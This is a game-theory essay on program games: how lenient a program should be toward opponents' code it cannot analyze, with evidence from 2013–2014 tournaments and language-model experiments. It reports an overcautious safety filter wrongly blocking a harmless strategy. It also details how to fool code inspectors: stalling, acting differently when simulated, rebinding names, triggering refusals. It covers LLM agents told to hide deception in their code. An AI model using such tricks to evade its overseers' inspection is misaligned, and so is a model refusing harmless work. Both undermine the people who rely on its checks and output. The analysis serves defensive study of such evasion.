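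Repetition also helps a player tell accidents from attacks. If 1 percent of a cooperator's moves go wrong, the chance of exactly five defections in ten rounds is about one in 40 million, so a player whose opponent alternates between cooperating and defecting can soon rule out bad luck. An inconclusive inspection is much weaker evidence of an attack, since an honest complex program can produce one as easily as a defector can. Repeating the inspection with the same budget usually gives the same result.

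Forgiveness is also less useful in a single program game than in a long, noisy repeated game. In the repeated game, one accident can set off retaliation that makes two tit for tat players lose points for many rounds, and forgiveness stops it. In the program game, a strict program that defects against an honest complex program may lose the benefit of cooperation in that meeting, but it does not start a chain of retaliation within the game.

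Unclear behavior was a handicap in Axelrod's tournaments. Hofstadter quotes Axelrod's warning that a player who is too complex to understand looks unresponsive, which leaves others with no reason to cooperate. The rule that finished last in the second tournament responded to its opponents, but so obscurely that it seemed not to. Otto Borufsen's entry, which came third, checked every 25 rounds whether its opponent seemed to be moving at random, and defected if so. A fully lenient program instead cooperates with opponents it cannot analyze.

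A designer whose program plays many one-shot games can recover some of the advantages of repetition by keeping records. If most opponents that cause inconclusive inspections turn out to defect, the designer can lower *q* for later games. Blocking individual attackers is harder, because an attacker can choose a new SEED for `worker`, check that the program still defects, and submit it as one nobody has seen before.

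## What tournaments and language-model experiments show

Calculations can put a limit on how lenient a program can safely be, but not on how often anyone writes an opaque defector or how well it does. Evidence on those two questions comes mainly from a small 2013 tournament and a few recent experiments with language models. In the tournament, the tricks that earned points seem to have worked mostly by leading inspectors to a false verdict, and much less by using up their time.

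### How the 2013 tournament scored a missing move

Alex Mennen ran the tournament on the discussion site LessWrong and published the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. The 21 entries were programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and each pair played one round. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". The payoffs T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the cap on *q* is 1/2, the same as for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

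A program could also crash, run out of time or return something other than "cooperate" or "defect". Mennen's rule gave that program the payoff it would have gotten by cooperating and its opponent the payoff for facing a defector. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent fails to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
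| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Fail to move** | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A program that fails to move scores the same as one that cooperates, and defecting scores higher than either whatever the opponent does, so players gain nothing by letting their own programs fail. They also gain nothing by making an opponent fail, because they score no more against an opponent that fails to move than against one that defects.

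The rule also limits what a slow defector can score. If the opponent simulates it without a timer, the opponent never returns a move and the defector gets 1. The defector gets 3 only if the opponent stops the simulation in time and then cooperates.

A defector got 1 point whether its opponent defected or timed out, but the opponent got 1 for defecting and 0 for timing out. Making an opponent time out instead of defecting therefore couldn't raise the defector's own total, but it could lower a rival's by a point. That mattered a little because the highest scorer won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50. A participant pointed this out before the deadline, and Mennen replied that the effect would be small.

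### The program that slept for nine seconds

An entrant called Quinn targeted that point. Quinn's program cooperated with the three entries that always cooperated, but against every other entry it slept for nine seconds and then defected.

One nine-second simulation of the program just fits into ten seconds, but two take 18. Quinn reasoned that an opponent who ran the program twice, against anything other than a simple cooperator, would discover that it defects and defect in return. Quinn would then get 1 point in any case and "might as well" take a point from the opponent.

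HonoreDB's program simulated its opponent twice against a disguised defector and had no timer, so it timed out when Quinn's program slept. It scored 0 and Quinn scored 1. Quinn later wondered whether the sleep had been a mistake, since HonoreDB's program had cooperated with another entry that defected against everybody. If it would also have cooperated with Quinn's program, Quinn would have scored 2 more points without the sleep. But it probably would have defected, because Quinn's program would have defected in both simulations.

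Quinn's program scored 33 in the tournament and tied for seventh place. A participant in the discussion ran the tournament another 100 times, and Quinn's program had the highest mean score.

| Program | Tournament score | Mean of 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy (defects at random, 80 percent of the time) | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 |
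| So8res | 33 | 32.93 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT (flips a coin) | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 (flips a coin) | 38 | 32.03 |
| Three programs that always cooperate | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.06 to 26.12 |

Luck had a large effect on the original ranking. The three unconditional cooperators behaved identically but finished up to 4 points apart. Over 100 repeats, they finished within 0.06 points of each other, and the two coin-flippers finished within half a point of each other. Quinn's 0.93-point lead over selbram is therefore probably real.

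In the tournament's original run, the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes this as a sign that analyzing code failed thoroughly. But in the repeats, four of the top five programs responded to their opponents' code, so the case against analyzing code is weaker than the official result suggests.

### Why Quinn's score does not measure stalling

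A slow program gains points for itself only when an opponent gives up on the simulation and cooperates, and nobody in the discussion identified an entry that did this, so 37.08 should not be read as the value of being slow. Several programs had timers, but a participant who looked through the code found that they defected against anyone who took too long. A slow defector gets 1 point from a strict program like these, the same as a fast defector.

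Quinn's score more likely came from the program's other feature, which is that it cooperates when it meets a simple cooperator and then defects in the real match. This lets it pass tests like the one in Mennen's announcement, which included a sample entry that cooperates with any program that would cooperate with a simple cooperator. BloodyShrimp, whose program exploited several opponents, found that more entrants than expected had used simple tests of this kind. Such a test finishes with the result "cooperates", so the inspecting program never uses its default for timeouts.

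The obvious comparison is the same program without the sleep, and nobody ran it.

One person did consider a lenient timeout but never learned enough Scheme to enter. The plan was to defect against an opponent that took too long against a short, simple defector, since it would have even more trouble with a complicated program. If the opponent was slow against a program that simulates its opponents, the plan was to cooperate, "maybe", because an honest program could reasonably need a while for that. This rule would have caught Quinn's program, which sleeps even against a one-line defector, but an opponent could easily evade it by delaying only in the harder test.

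Quinn had also heard that other players might strip out sleep commands before running an opponent. To fool any that did, the program contained a condition on elapsed time that could never hold in a normal run, though nobody had actually stripped the commands. To guard against such a check, an inspector that removes the delay from `sleeper` also has to adjust the clock so that nine seconds seem to have passed.

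### A program that behaved differently in simulation

selbram's program came second in the repeats and did not stall at all. Its advantage came from a detail of the rules. Programs did not receive their own source code, so a program that simulated its opponent against itself first had to generate a copy of itself to hand over. A program that prints its own source code is called a quine.

The generated copy often did the same thing as the submitted file but differed from it in the text. A copy of that copy, however, was usually identical to it. selbram's program checked whether the opponent's code reproduced itself exactly:

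- In the real match, it received the submitted file, which produced a slightly different copy. It defected.
- In a simulation, it received the copy, which reproduced itself exactly. It could then cooperate.

HonoreDB worked this out after the tournament, and selbram confirmed the check. selbram had meant it mainly as a way to defect against programs that didn't seriously simulate their opponents, rather than as a trap, and had expected far more mutual cooperation.

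The program that selbram submitted defected in all 20 of its matches and scored 34, which means that seven opponents cooperated with it (7 × 3 + 13 × 1). A participant who checked why found that five of the seven had barely inspected it and would have cooperated with a one-line defector too. Another was Margaret Sy's random program. The seventh, HonoreDB's, was the only inspector that selbram's program seems to have misled, and even HonoreDB was not sure that this was more than luck. The seven cooperators gave selbram 14 more points than mutual defection would have. At most 2 of those points came from misleading an inspector, and 10 came from the five opponents that had barely inspected the program.

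BloodyShrimp used the same weakness deliberately. It recorded the size of the opponent's code and defected if the size changed from one copy to the next, on the assumption that most such programs would change size only once. It exploited several opponents this way, but the check also caused some of its mutual defections.

These tricks would work on a strict program as well as on a lenient one. A designer can prevent them by making sure that a simulated opponent receives exactly the file it would receive in the real match. The designer can test this by playing against an opponent that cooperates only when the code it receives differs from the submitted file, even by one character.

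### Screening rules and the programs they would have hit

Some participants planned to judge code by its form. Before the deadline, So8res announced a program that would look near the start of its opponent's code for a conditional statement whose first branch returned "cooperate". If it found one, it might cooperate, depending on the condition. Otherwise it would defect. So8res advised everyone to put as little code as possible before the cooperative branch.

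Another participant suggested getting around the rule by writing "if 1 equals 1, cooperate" after a line that redefined "equals" so that the test always failed. So8res answered that the analyzer would have caught the redefinition, but conceded that determining whether a condition holds is not much easier than determining what the whole program does, and came to prefer simulation. `worker` would also pass the announced check if its cooperative branch were written first. It needs no redefinition because its condition depends on a long calculation.

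A second participant, who never finished an entry, planned to treat any language feature the analyzer couldn't handle as defection. After the tournament, this participant reviewed the entries to see what the rule would have encountered. Four of them, by selbram, BloodyShrimp, nshepperd and So8res, were too long to analyze in detail.

| Feature | Which of the four longest programs used it | Proposed treatment |
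|---|---|---|
| Running code in separate threads | All four | Another participant wanted to ban it |
| Quasiquotation, a shorthand for building code from fixed and variable parts | All four | Considered as grounds for defecting, then dropped as unreasonable |
| Changing the value of an existing variable | selbram's and So8res's; the other two used a related function | Considered as grounds for defecting |
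| Asking for a random number without giving a range | selbram's | Grounds for defecting in any future contest |

These features had ordinary uses. selbram's program needed the random number only to produce a 1-in-100 chance. BloodyShrimp's program used its variable-setting function so that simulated code could find its variables. The participant who compiled the list had also planned to use quasiquotation, so a rule against it would have counted against that participant's own program.

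According to the same participant, threads were the only way to put a time limit on a simulation in that version of Scheme. A rule against threads would therefore have penalized the programs that had protected themselves from slow defectors, but not `worker`, which used a single plain loop. Three of the four longest programs also finished in the top five in the repeats. The fourth, nshepperd's, had a bug that made it crash when it simulated certain opponents.

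BloodyShrimp objected that a program that treated unfamiliar features as defection would end up in too many mutual defections to win, at least in a field with many programs that simulate their opponents and copy the result. BloodyShrimp had some evidence for this, because most of the mutual defections in that program's matches, excluding those with random opponents, were with programs that reacted to the contents of its code or ran badly flawed tests of its behavior.

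One entry screened opponents' code for certain words. It cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained "quine", and it would have cooperated with a one-line defector because that contains none of "quine", "eval" and "thread". A list of suspicious words can therefore favor the simplest defectors. The entry finished last in both the tournament and the repeats, but its name, SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, suggests it was written in a hurry, so its result is not a fair test of the best possible screen.

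### A lenient timeout in 2014

The next year's tournament let programs run their opponents but not read their code. Eleven programs played 100-round games, and the organizer ran the tournament 1,000 times. One entry, TwoFacedTit, simulated its opponent against a simple test program and leniently cooperated if it got no answer within 10 milliseconds. Another, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, defected if a simulation did not finish and never cooperated again after its opponent defected.

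In two of the 1,000 runs, one of these programs unexpectedly defected against the other around the middle of the game, and both defected for the rest of it. Each lost roughly 100 of the 300 points available from full cooperation. Participants suspected that a simulation had taken unusually long, though nobody confirmed this. If they were right, normal variation in a computer's speed can set off mutual defection without any attacker.

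The records contain no sign that anyone stalled TwoFacedTit on purpose. Its opponents could not read the 10-millisecond rule, so they had no easy way to know that stalling would benefit them.

### How well language models see through disguised code

None of the 2013 entrants had a language model to read an opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how much one could help, using the 239 repeated-game strategies on which their best model was 88 percent accurate. They also tested whether disguising the code without changing its logic made it harder to predict. In one version they removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often reveal the strategy. In another they also replaced function and variable names with random strings.

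| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning before answering | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning before answering | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

When every name in the code was scrambled, o4-mini got about nine more answers wrong out of 239. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. A defector that relies on confusing names therefore has little chance of fooling a good model.

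However, scrambling a program's names does not make its action any harder to calculate. A model could understand every line of `worker` and still have to run the whole loop to find its action. The strategies in the test averaged 76 lines and came from a public library, and none was written to be hard to analyze. The accuracy figures may therefore be a poor guide to how well models would handle opaque defectors.

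The amount of reasoning mattered more than the names. Mistral Small got 40 percent right on the original code when it had to answer at once, and about 80 percent when it could reason first. A designer who uses a language model as an inspector should set its reasoning limit as carefully as any other limit on inspection, because an opponent may write code that takes more reasoning to analyze than the limit allows.

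The models were also less accurate on the 85 strategies that make random choices. This may be partly due to the scoring, because the correct label depended on how a strategy happened to play when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran it. A strategy that defects 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of cooperating in all ten rounds, so a model could read the code correctly and still be marked wrong.

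A model can avoid false verdicts if it has to prove its answer. Duclaux and colleagues had an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models write some of the proofs of how their programs act against each other, and Lean checked each proof. Because Lean rejects faulty proofs, the agent's mistakes lead to inconclusive inspections, which a leniency rate can handle.

### Deceptive programs written by language models

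Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs. Two agents, both using Kimi K2, played each other in ten stages. At each stage, each agent wrote a plan in English and then a Python program to carry it out. The programs played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players collect colored coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their color. Before the next stage, each agent saw the code its opponent had just used. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing.

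Some agents had to maximize their score, some had to do so without deceiving or harming their opponent, and some could mislead the opponent through the logic or presentation of their code. The last group was instructed to build in any deception without revealing it in the code.

GPT-4o, which classified the agents' plans and programs, found the most exploitation attempts among the deceptive agents, the only ones that often wrote code meant mainly to mislead. They did not substantially outscore their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which agents would spread in a population where higher scorers multiply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximizers always took over.

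The one deceptive program published in full comes from the Coin Game. The opponent always moved toward a coin by a fixed rule. The agent planned to try out each of its moves, predict the opponent's reply, and choose the move with the best result. To hide this, it planned to add a decoy function that did nothing, include a comment describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule, and reuse the opponent's own functions so that the code would look "harmless and familiar".

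Most of the disguise never made it into the code. The final program has no decoy function and no comments, which the instructions for writing the code had forbidden. Its search through possible moves is plainly visible in a short loop. The opponent's previous program had not examined its opponents' decision rules, so there was probably no inspection to evade. The program may well have scored better because it predicted its opponent, but nothing suggests that being hard to read helped.

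There is no sign of a general move toward unreadable code either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs became simpler from stage to stage as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. Programs became more complex in the Coin Game, but that game requires more planning. In both games, programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and then relied more on past moves. Agents have little reason to write unreadable code when opponents rarely read it, so these experiments are weaker evidence about one-shot games, where there are no past moves to use.

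A smaller experiment came closer to testing a default for when a program can't analyze its opponent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that use simple checks of the opponent's code text and cooperate with similar programs. The instructions suggested caution toward very long and complex code, and a fallback such as tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive. In ten games of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases in which both had cooperated in the previous round. But they only played each other, so the experiment didn't test whether a defector could exploit them, for example by keeping its code short to avoid suspicion.

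### When the inspector misreads or refuses

In Glass, players write their strategies in ordinary English instead of code. A language model applies one player's strategy to the other's text and decides whether to split a pot of 60 equally or take it all. Each pair plays twice so that both players decide. Glass measures payoffs on a logarithmic scale, on which sharing lowers the decider's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the other player's by 3.43.

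An author loses about five times as much when a conditional cooperator misreads their text as they would save by refusing to share once. This ratio gives authors a strong reason to write clearly and also makes leniency fairly safe. The cap 1 − *c*/*b* is about 0.8, so a player could share with four in five unreadable opponents before unreadable defection did as well as recognizable cooperation.

Glass had Claude Opus 4.6 judge all 81 combinations of the nine strategies, and two other models gave the same decision in 79 and 78 cases. The disagreements were about borderline questions, such as whether a player who shares with defectors deserves punishment. High agreement is to be expected here because the strategies were short texts written to be understood.

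In the experiment, inspection also failed in eight cases because the safety filters of one model, Claude Fable 5, wrongly flagged a harmless strategy as a cybersecurity risk and blocked it. Glass had another model judge those cases. A program that relies on a language model needs a rule for refusals, and if that rule is to cooperate, a defector can try to trigger a refusal on purpose. Adding a suspicious-looking passage to a program is much easier than designing a calculation that takes 9.8 seconds. Tests should therefore include a one-line defector containing text that the model is likely to refuse to process.

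### What nobody has measured

No experiment has measured how much a defector gains from being opaque when it plays a lenient program. In the 2013 tournament the known timers were in strict programs, and in the 2014 tournament nobody could read the lenient rule. The language-model experiments used programs that a reader could analyze in the time available.

Mennen published the code for the 2013 entries, so a first test would take little work. Someone could remove the sleep from Quinn's program and run the tournament 100 times with each version. With the original entries, the two versions should score about the same. The tester could then change the programs with timers so that they cooperate after a timeout with probability *q*. Each program that switches from strict to fully lenient should add 2 points to the sleeping version's score, or 0.9 at *q* = 0.45. After 100 runs, the two identical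 coin-flippers differed by only 0.45 points, so an effect of 2 points would be easy to see.

Replacing the defecting sleeper with one that sleeps and then cooperates would show how much slow but cooperative programs lose against strict ones. Nobody has estimated what share of hard-to-analyze programs are cooperative in any realistic setting, and the best leniency rate depends heavily on that share.

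It is also unclear whether language models would find the exploit without help. *RevengeBench* (2026) has a protocol that could test this. A fixed program plays repeatedly against a coding agent, which revises its own program after each round. The agent has either only the rules of the game, a reconstruction of the fixed program's code, or the actual code. A researcher could use a lenient program as the fixed opponent, count how often agents start writing slow or unprovable defectors, and measure how much sooner they do so when they can read the leniency rate.

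We lack figures for how often language models acting as inspectors give false "cooperates" verdicts, and how often they give "undecided" verdicts, on code written to defeat them. A suitable test would include both versions of `worker`. A model that confidently labels either version without doing the calculation is guessing, even if the label is right.

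## Choosing a penalty for unreadable code and counting its cost to honest programs

Any penalty on unreadable code reduces what a defector gains from hiding, but it also penalizes honest complex programs. The designer of a single program can lower *q* or have the program defect against all unreadable programs. Only whoever sets the game's rules can penalize computation or restrict the language that programs may use.

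### What an honest program loses

Suppose an honest complex program makes the same move as the lenient program it faces. Each gets R if the lenient program cooperates and P if it defects. Compared with being readable, the honest program's expected loss per meeting is

(1 − q)(R − P),

which is 1 point at *q* = 1/2 and 2 points at *q* = 0. The lenient program loses the same amount.

An honest program can easily match the lenient program's move if the lenient program always cooperates or always defects after an inconclusive inspection, because the source code shows which it does. If the lenient program instead cooperates with a probability q between 0 and 1, the honest program would have to read the random draw to match it. The designer should hide that draw because a defector could use it too. An honest program that can't read the draw and cooperates anyway gets 0 whenever the lenient program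 defects, so it loses (1 − q)(R − S) on average.

| Leniency rate *q* | Loss if the honest program matches | Loss if it always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |

These losses occur only when the inspection is inconclusive. If a fifth of a program's opponents can't read it and all of them are strict, it loses an average of 0.4 points per meeting by matching, or 0.6 by always cooperating.

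### Lowering the leniency rate

Lowering *q* by 0.1 reduces the score of every unreadable program. An opaque defector loses 0.4 points per meeting, while an honest program that matches loses 0.2. The defector loses more because it had more to gain.

When *q* is below the cap of 1/2, opaque defection already earns fewer points than readable cooperation, so lowering *q* further mainly reduces losses to players who would defect anyway. If *q* drops from 0.45 to 0, the lenient program saves 0.45 points in each meeting with an opaque defector but loses 0.9 points in each meeting with an honest program that matches.

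Once inspection fails, a defector gains nothing by making its code even harder to read. It can instead try to predict the draw, or trick the inspector into returning "cooperates", in which case *q* never applies.

### Defecting on everything unreadable

DUPOC defects against cooperators written in "spaghetti code," which Critch and colleagues count in its favor. It also cooperates with programs that always cooperate with easily verified cooperators, so it encourages others to reward readable code. Critch and colleagues left open when this practice would spread through a whole population.

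DUPOC may penalize even short, tidy cooperators such as CupodTrollBot, which defects only against CUPOD. Against DUPOC, CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, finds none, and cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether DUPOC can prove within its budget that this search fails. If it can't, DUPOC gets 5 and CupodTrollBot gets 0. CupodTrollBot's author could probably avoid the problem by having it compare its opponent's text directly with CUPOD's instead of searching for a proof that they match.

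The designer of a strict program may not notice these mistakes, because defecting on an honest cooperator raises the strict program's score from 3 to 5.

Whether a program counts as unreadable also depends on the inspector. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced every name in the code with random strings, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 85.1 to 83.8 percent when it could reason before answering. Qwen 2.5 Coder, which answered immediately, fell from 68.5 to 49.8 percent. A company that scrambles names to protect trade secrets would thus lose little if GPT-4.1 inspected its code but a lot if Qwen did. Improving the inspector before making the default stricter spares some honest programs without reducing safety.

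A designer might try to write a program that defects only against programs that would exploit its cooperation. Critch and colleagues' DIMCID ("Defect if My Cooperation Implies Defection") searches for a proof that "if I cooperate, the other program defects". It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with a one-line program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that, with a large enough proof-search budget, it defects against every program.

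In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A few extra lines therefore turn a proof that DIMCID defects into a proof of the statement it searches for. The prediction that it defects is self-fulfilling, as it is for two CUPODs, so DIMCID exploits even the most readable cooperator.

### Charging for computation time

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1 and *t* counts only the steps that player's own program takes. A player whose program never finishes gets zero.

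Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². At a billion steps per second, `worker` takes 9.8 billion steps, so the penalty lowers its payoff from 5 to 4.95, which is too small a reduction to deter anyone.

The charge is more useful as a replacement for the hard time limit. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) object that under a fixed limit of 100 seconds, a player who needs 101 seconds fails completely. `worker` relies on the same sudden cutoff. Without a deadline, a lenient program can keep simulating, and an opponent that tries to outlast it is charged for every extra step.

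After 511 billion steps, or about eight and a half minutes, δᵗ is 0.6. This reduces a defector's payoff of 5 to 3, the same as a quick, readable cooperator gets. A program that simulates its opponent for that many steps can therefore cooperate every time it gives up, instead of at most half the time, the normal cap on *q*. If it cooperates only three quarters of the time, 288 billion steps are enough.

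Most honest programs would lose little. One that needs ten seconds loses 0.03 points, whereas it would lose 2 points against a strict program. One that really needs eight and a half minutes loses 1.2 points. The lenient program loses a similar amount in each of these meetings because it also loses points for running its simulations.

That expense is a reason to skip inspections. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a player who gets $2 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for giving up. If the number is large enough, working out the answer costs more than the extra dollar, so the player gives up. An inspector might likewise save money by stopping after one second, but a defector could then run for slightly longer and keep almost all of the 5 points. The lenient program's source code must therefore commit it to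 the full simulation.

Three other details determine whether the charge works:

- **It should be for steps, not elapsed time.** Fortnow and Santhanam point out that a player with a faster computer is effectively more patient. If the defector's computer is ten times as fast and the charge is for elapsed time, outlasting the same simulation leaves it with 4.75 points instead of 3.
- **The inspector should simulate.** Fortnow and Santhanam study a game in which Alice names a number and Bob tries to factor it. Posing the problem is cheap and solving it may be very expensive, so the charge can favor Alice. An inspector that searches for proofs about `worker` is in Bob's position, whereas one that simulates `worker` needs only about as many steps as `worker` itself.
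- **Payoffs should not be negative.** A discount makes a loss smaller, so it rewards delay. Adding the same amount to every payoff also changes players' incentives here, which it doesn't do without a discount.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) finds that the simulation cost that produces the best outcome for everyone varies between games, and that letting one player simulate the other can harm both.

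In Halpern and Pass's framework, a penalty can also apply to memory, program size or the use of randomness. Penalizing memory can support cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds. A player using tit for tat has to remember only the last move, but a player who wants to defect in the final round has to count rounds. In a long enough game with discounted payoffs, the penalty for the extra memory is larger than the gain from defecting.

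The penalty works there because defecting takes more memory than cooperating. `worker` and a cooperative version with the return statements swapped use exactly the same resources, so no penalty on resource use can separate them. A penalty on program size would be worse, because it would be large for a million-line purchasing program and almost zero for `worker`.

### Restricting the language

Tennenholtz's ban on loops would stop `worker` from hiding a long calculation in a few lines. A program without loops takes at most about as many steps as it has instructions, so limiting its length also limits how long it can run. But an honest program could no longer simulate an opponent as long as itself. It could still compare the opponent's text with its own, as Tennenholtz's exact-copy program does.

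A player can also impose a restriction privately. In a different tournament, described in *The Darwin Game*, one entrant worried about slow opponents and code planted to get simulators disqualified, so the entrant's program simulated only opponents with two or fewer opening parentheses in their source code. This kept simulations short, but it excluded any honest program with a few function calls, and an attacker could have met the condition by writing compact code.

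The August 2026 post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* uses a more carefully chosen restriction for its inspector. The inspector looks for "nice" programs, which cooperate with an opponent that they believe will cooperate with them. It edits a copy of the opponent's code, replacing every call that simulates the inspector's move against the opponent with "cooperate". It also fills in its own source code as the opponent's input, so a test such as "is the other player DefectBot?" is false and the branch that depends on it disappears. The inspector cooperates if the edited program can no longer reach a return statement that defects, and defects otherwise.

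The ε-grounded FairBot passes, because both of its branches return "cooperate" after the edit.

An earlier version of the inspector replaced every call to itself, including calls that computed its move against a third program. A defector could exploit this by cooperating only if the inspector cooperates with DefectBot. The replacement made that condition true, so the defector passed inspection, but in the real game the condition was false and it defected. The post therefore limits the replacement to calls about the two programs playing the game.

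The edit depends on recognizing those calls in the text, so the post would ban programs from aliasing the opponent (giving it a second name), copying it or rebinding it. If a program sets `rival = other` and then calls `rival(me)`, an inspector that searches for `other(me)` misses the call. The inspector then can't tell what the call returns, so it may defect on an honest program.

Rebinding makes an existing name refer to something else, which is more dangerous:

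```
def rebinder(other):
    other = defectbot         # no longer the real opponent
    if other(rebinder) == COOPERATE:
        return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

The call has the approved form, so the inspector replaces it with "cooperate" and classifies the program as nice. In the real game, the call runs DefectBot, so `rebinder` always defects.

Banning these practices would rule out a lot of ordinary code. Passing the opponent to a helper function or storing it in a list gives it a new name, so honest authors would have to rewrite programs that do either. Some of the 2013 screening rules would have similarly penalized common language features.

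Even with the bans, the inspector needs a default. `worker` doesn't call its opponent, so the edit leaves it unchanged, with both return statements in place. The inspector defects on both `worker` and its cooperative twin.

The inspector also defects against its own copy, so each gets 1. The copy edits its opponent's code instead of simulating it, so it contains no simulation call for the inspector to replace, and the inspector can't predict what it will do. Strict proof-searching programs, however, can cooperate with their own copies, a result that *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* tries to make intuitive.

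BudgetBot shows that a nice program can still defect against one that cooperates. The inspector correctly determines that BudgetBot will cooperate with any program it predicts will cooperate, but BudgetBot has only a second to make that prediction. If its simulation of the inspector takes longer, it defects and gets 5 while the inspector gets 0, even though neither program's author intended to exploit anyone.

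A defector can do the same thing on purpose:

```
def hasty(other):
    try:
        with timeout(0.001):
            return other(hasty)
    except Timeout:
        return DEFECT
```

`hasty` differs from BudgetBot only in its time limit. After the edit, nothing slow remains inside the timer, so `hasty` passes the test. If the inspector needs more than a millisecond to run, `hasty` defects in every real game. To catch it, the inspector would need to check that the opponent's time limit is longer than the inspector's own running time. A ban on timers would stop `hasty`, but it would also leave honest simulators without protection from slow opponents.

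### When unreadable code is evidence of bad intent

Unreadable code is evidence of bad intent only if defectors write it more often than honest authors do. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. If the two groups are equally common, and all defectors' programs but only 5 percent of honest programs are unreadable, an unreadable program is 20 times as likely to come from a defector as from an honest author.

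The chance that an unreadable program is honest also depends on the overall shares of honest programs and defectors. Suppose 90 percent of programs are honest and the rest are defectors. Of every 1,000 programs, 45 are honest but unreadable and 100 are unreadable defectors, so an unreadable program has a 45/145, or 31 percent, chance of being honest. If 95 percent of programs are honest, the chance is 47.5/97.5, or 49 percent.

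Let *p* be that chance. If honest programs match the lenient program's move, cooperating with an unreadable program has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and defecting gets P. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

p ≥ (P − S)/(R − S),

which is 1/3. In the table, all defectors are unreadable, and bold marks the cases in which cooperating pays.

| Honest programs | 5% of them unreadable | 20% unreadable | 60% unreadable |
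|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | **44%** | **71%** |
| 90% | 31% | **64%** | **84%** |
| 95% | **49%** | **79%** | **92%** |

Unreadable code is therefore a good reason to defect where honest programs are nearly always simple, but not where most useful software is hard to analyze, even if every defecting program is unreadable.

The choice between leniency and strictness makes little difference in the two cases near the threshold. Over 1,000 meetings, a fully lenient program scores 10 points less than a strict one when 10 percent of programs are defectors, and 45 points more when 5 percent are. If a program lost more points by cooperating with a defector, the threshold would rise quickly. At S = −10, it would be an 85 percent chance that an unreadable program is honest.

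The threshold is lower for a rule-maker who also counts what honest authors lose. When the lenient program cooperates with a matching honest program, the two players gain 4 points in total, and when it cooperates with a defector, it loses 1 point. If the rule-maker ignores the defector's gain, cooperation is worthwhile once *p* reaches 1/5. Leniency is then the better choice in the 31 percent case, although strictness is better for the lenient program alone.

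A program can apply this kind of threshold directly. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, each program is given only the probability that it faces each possible opponent. It cooperates if the probability of facing a program it would cooperate with is at least a threshold α. The researchers varied the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed, and looked for the smallest share at which full cooperation could be an equilibrium.

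With information about the programs' behavior, that level was 14 percent at α = 0.5 and 48 percent at α = 0.8. At α = 1, the programs had to identify their opponents exactly. Below these levels, the simulated populations mostly ended in mutual defection. Demanding too much certainty can therefore end cooperation even for programs that are fairly easy to read.

### How the answer shifts as people adapt

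The base-rate calculation treats the population as fixed, but the designer's choice affects who writes unreadable code.

Leniency attracts defectors. If 5 percent of honest programs are unreadable, cooperating is no longer worthwhile once defectors make up more than about 9 percent of the population. If a designer chooses *q* = 1 when defectors make up 5 percent, opaque defectors score 5 points and readable cooperators score 3, so the defectors' share may soon pass 9 percent.

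Leniency also gives existing defectors more reason to hide. Against strict programs, an opaque defector gets 1, the same as an open one, so many may not bother with opaque code. Suppose 10 percent of programs are defectors but only a quarter of those are opaque. An unreadable program then has a 64 percent chance of being honest. If the designer becomes lenient because of that figure and the other defectors start hiding, the chance falls to 31 percent. Data that a designer collects with a strict program will therefore make leniency look safer than it is.

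Honest authors also respond to a strict policy. If they simplify their code until only 2 percent of their programs are unreadable, the chance that an unreadable program is honest falls from 31 to 15 percent. The policy then looks better justified than when the designer adopted it, partly because it reduced the number of unreadable honest programs. The honest authors whose code remains unreadable are probably those who find simplifying hardest.

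These pressures can balance. Suppose authors choose between an honest program and an unreadable one that defects, before they know whether the honest one will be readable. At *q* = 0.49, both choices score about the same. If about 9 percent of authors choose the defecting program, the lenient program scores the same whether it cooperates or defects on unreadable code, so changing *q* would not raise its score.

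A penalty for randomness would upset this balance, because always cooperating or always defecting would carry a smaller penalty than choosing at random. Halpern and Pass show the same effect in rock-paper-scissors, which has no equilibrium if random strategies carry a larger penalty than fixed ones.

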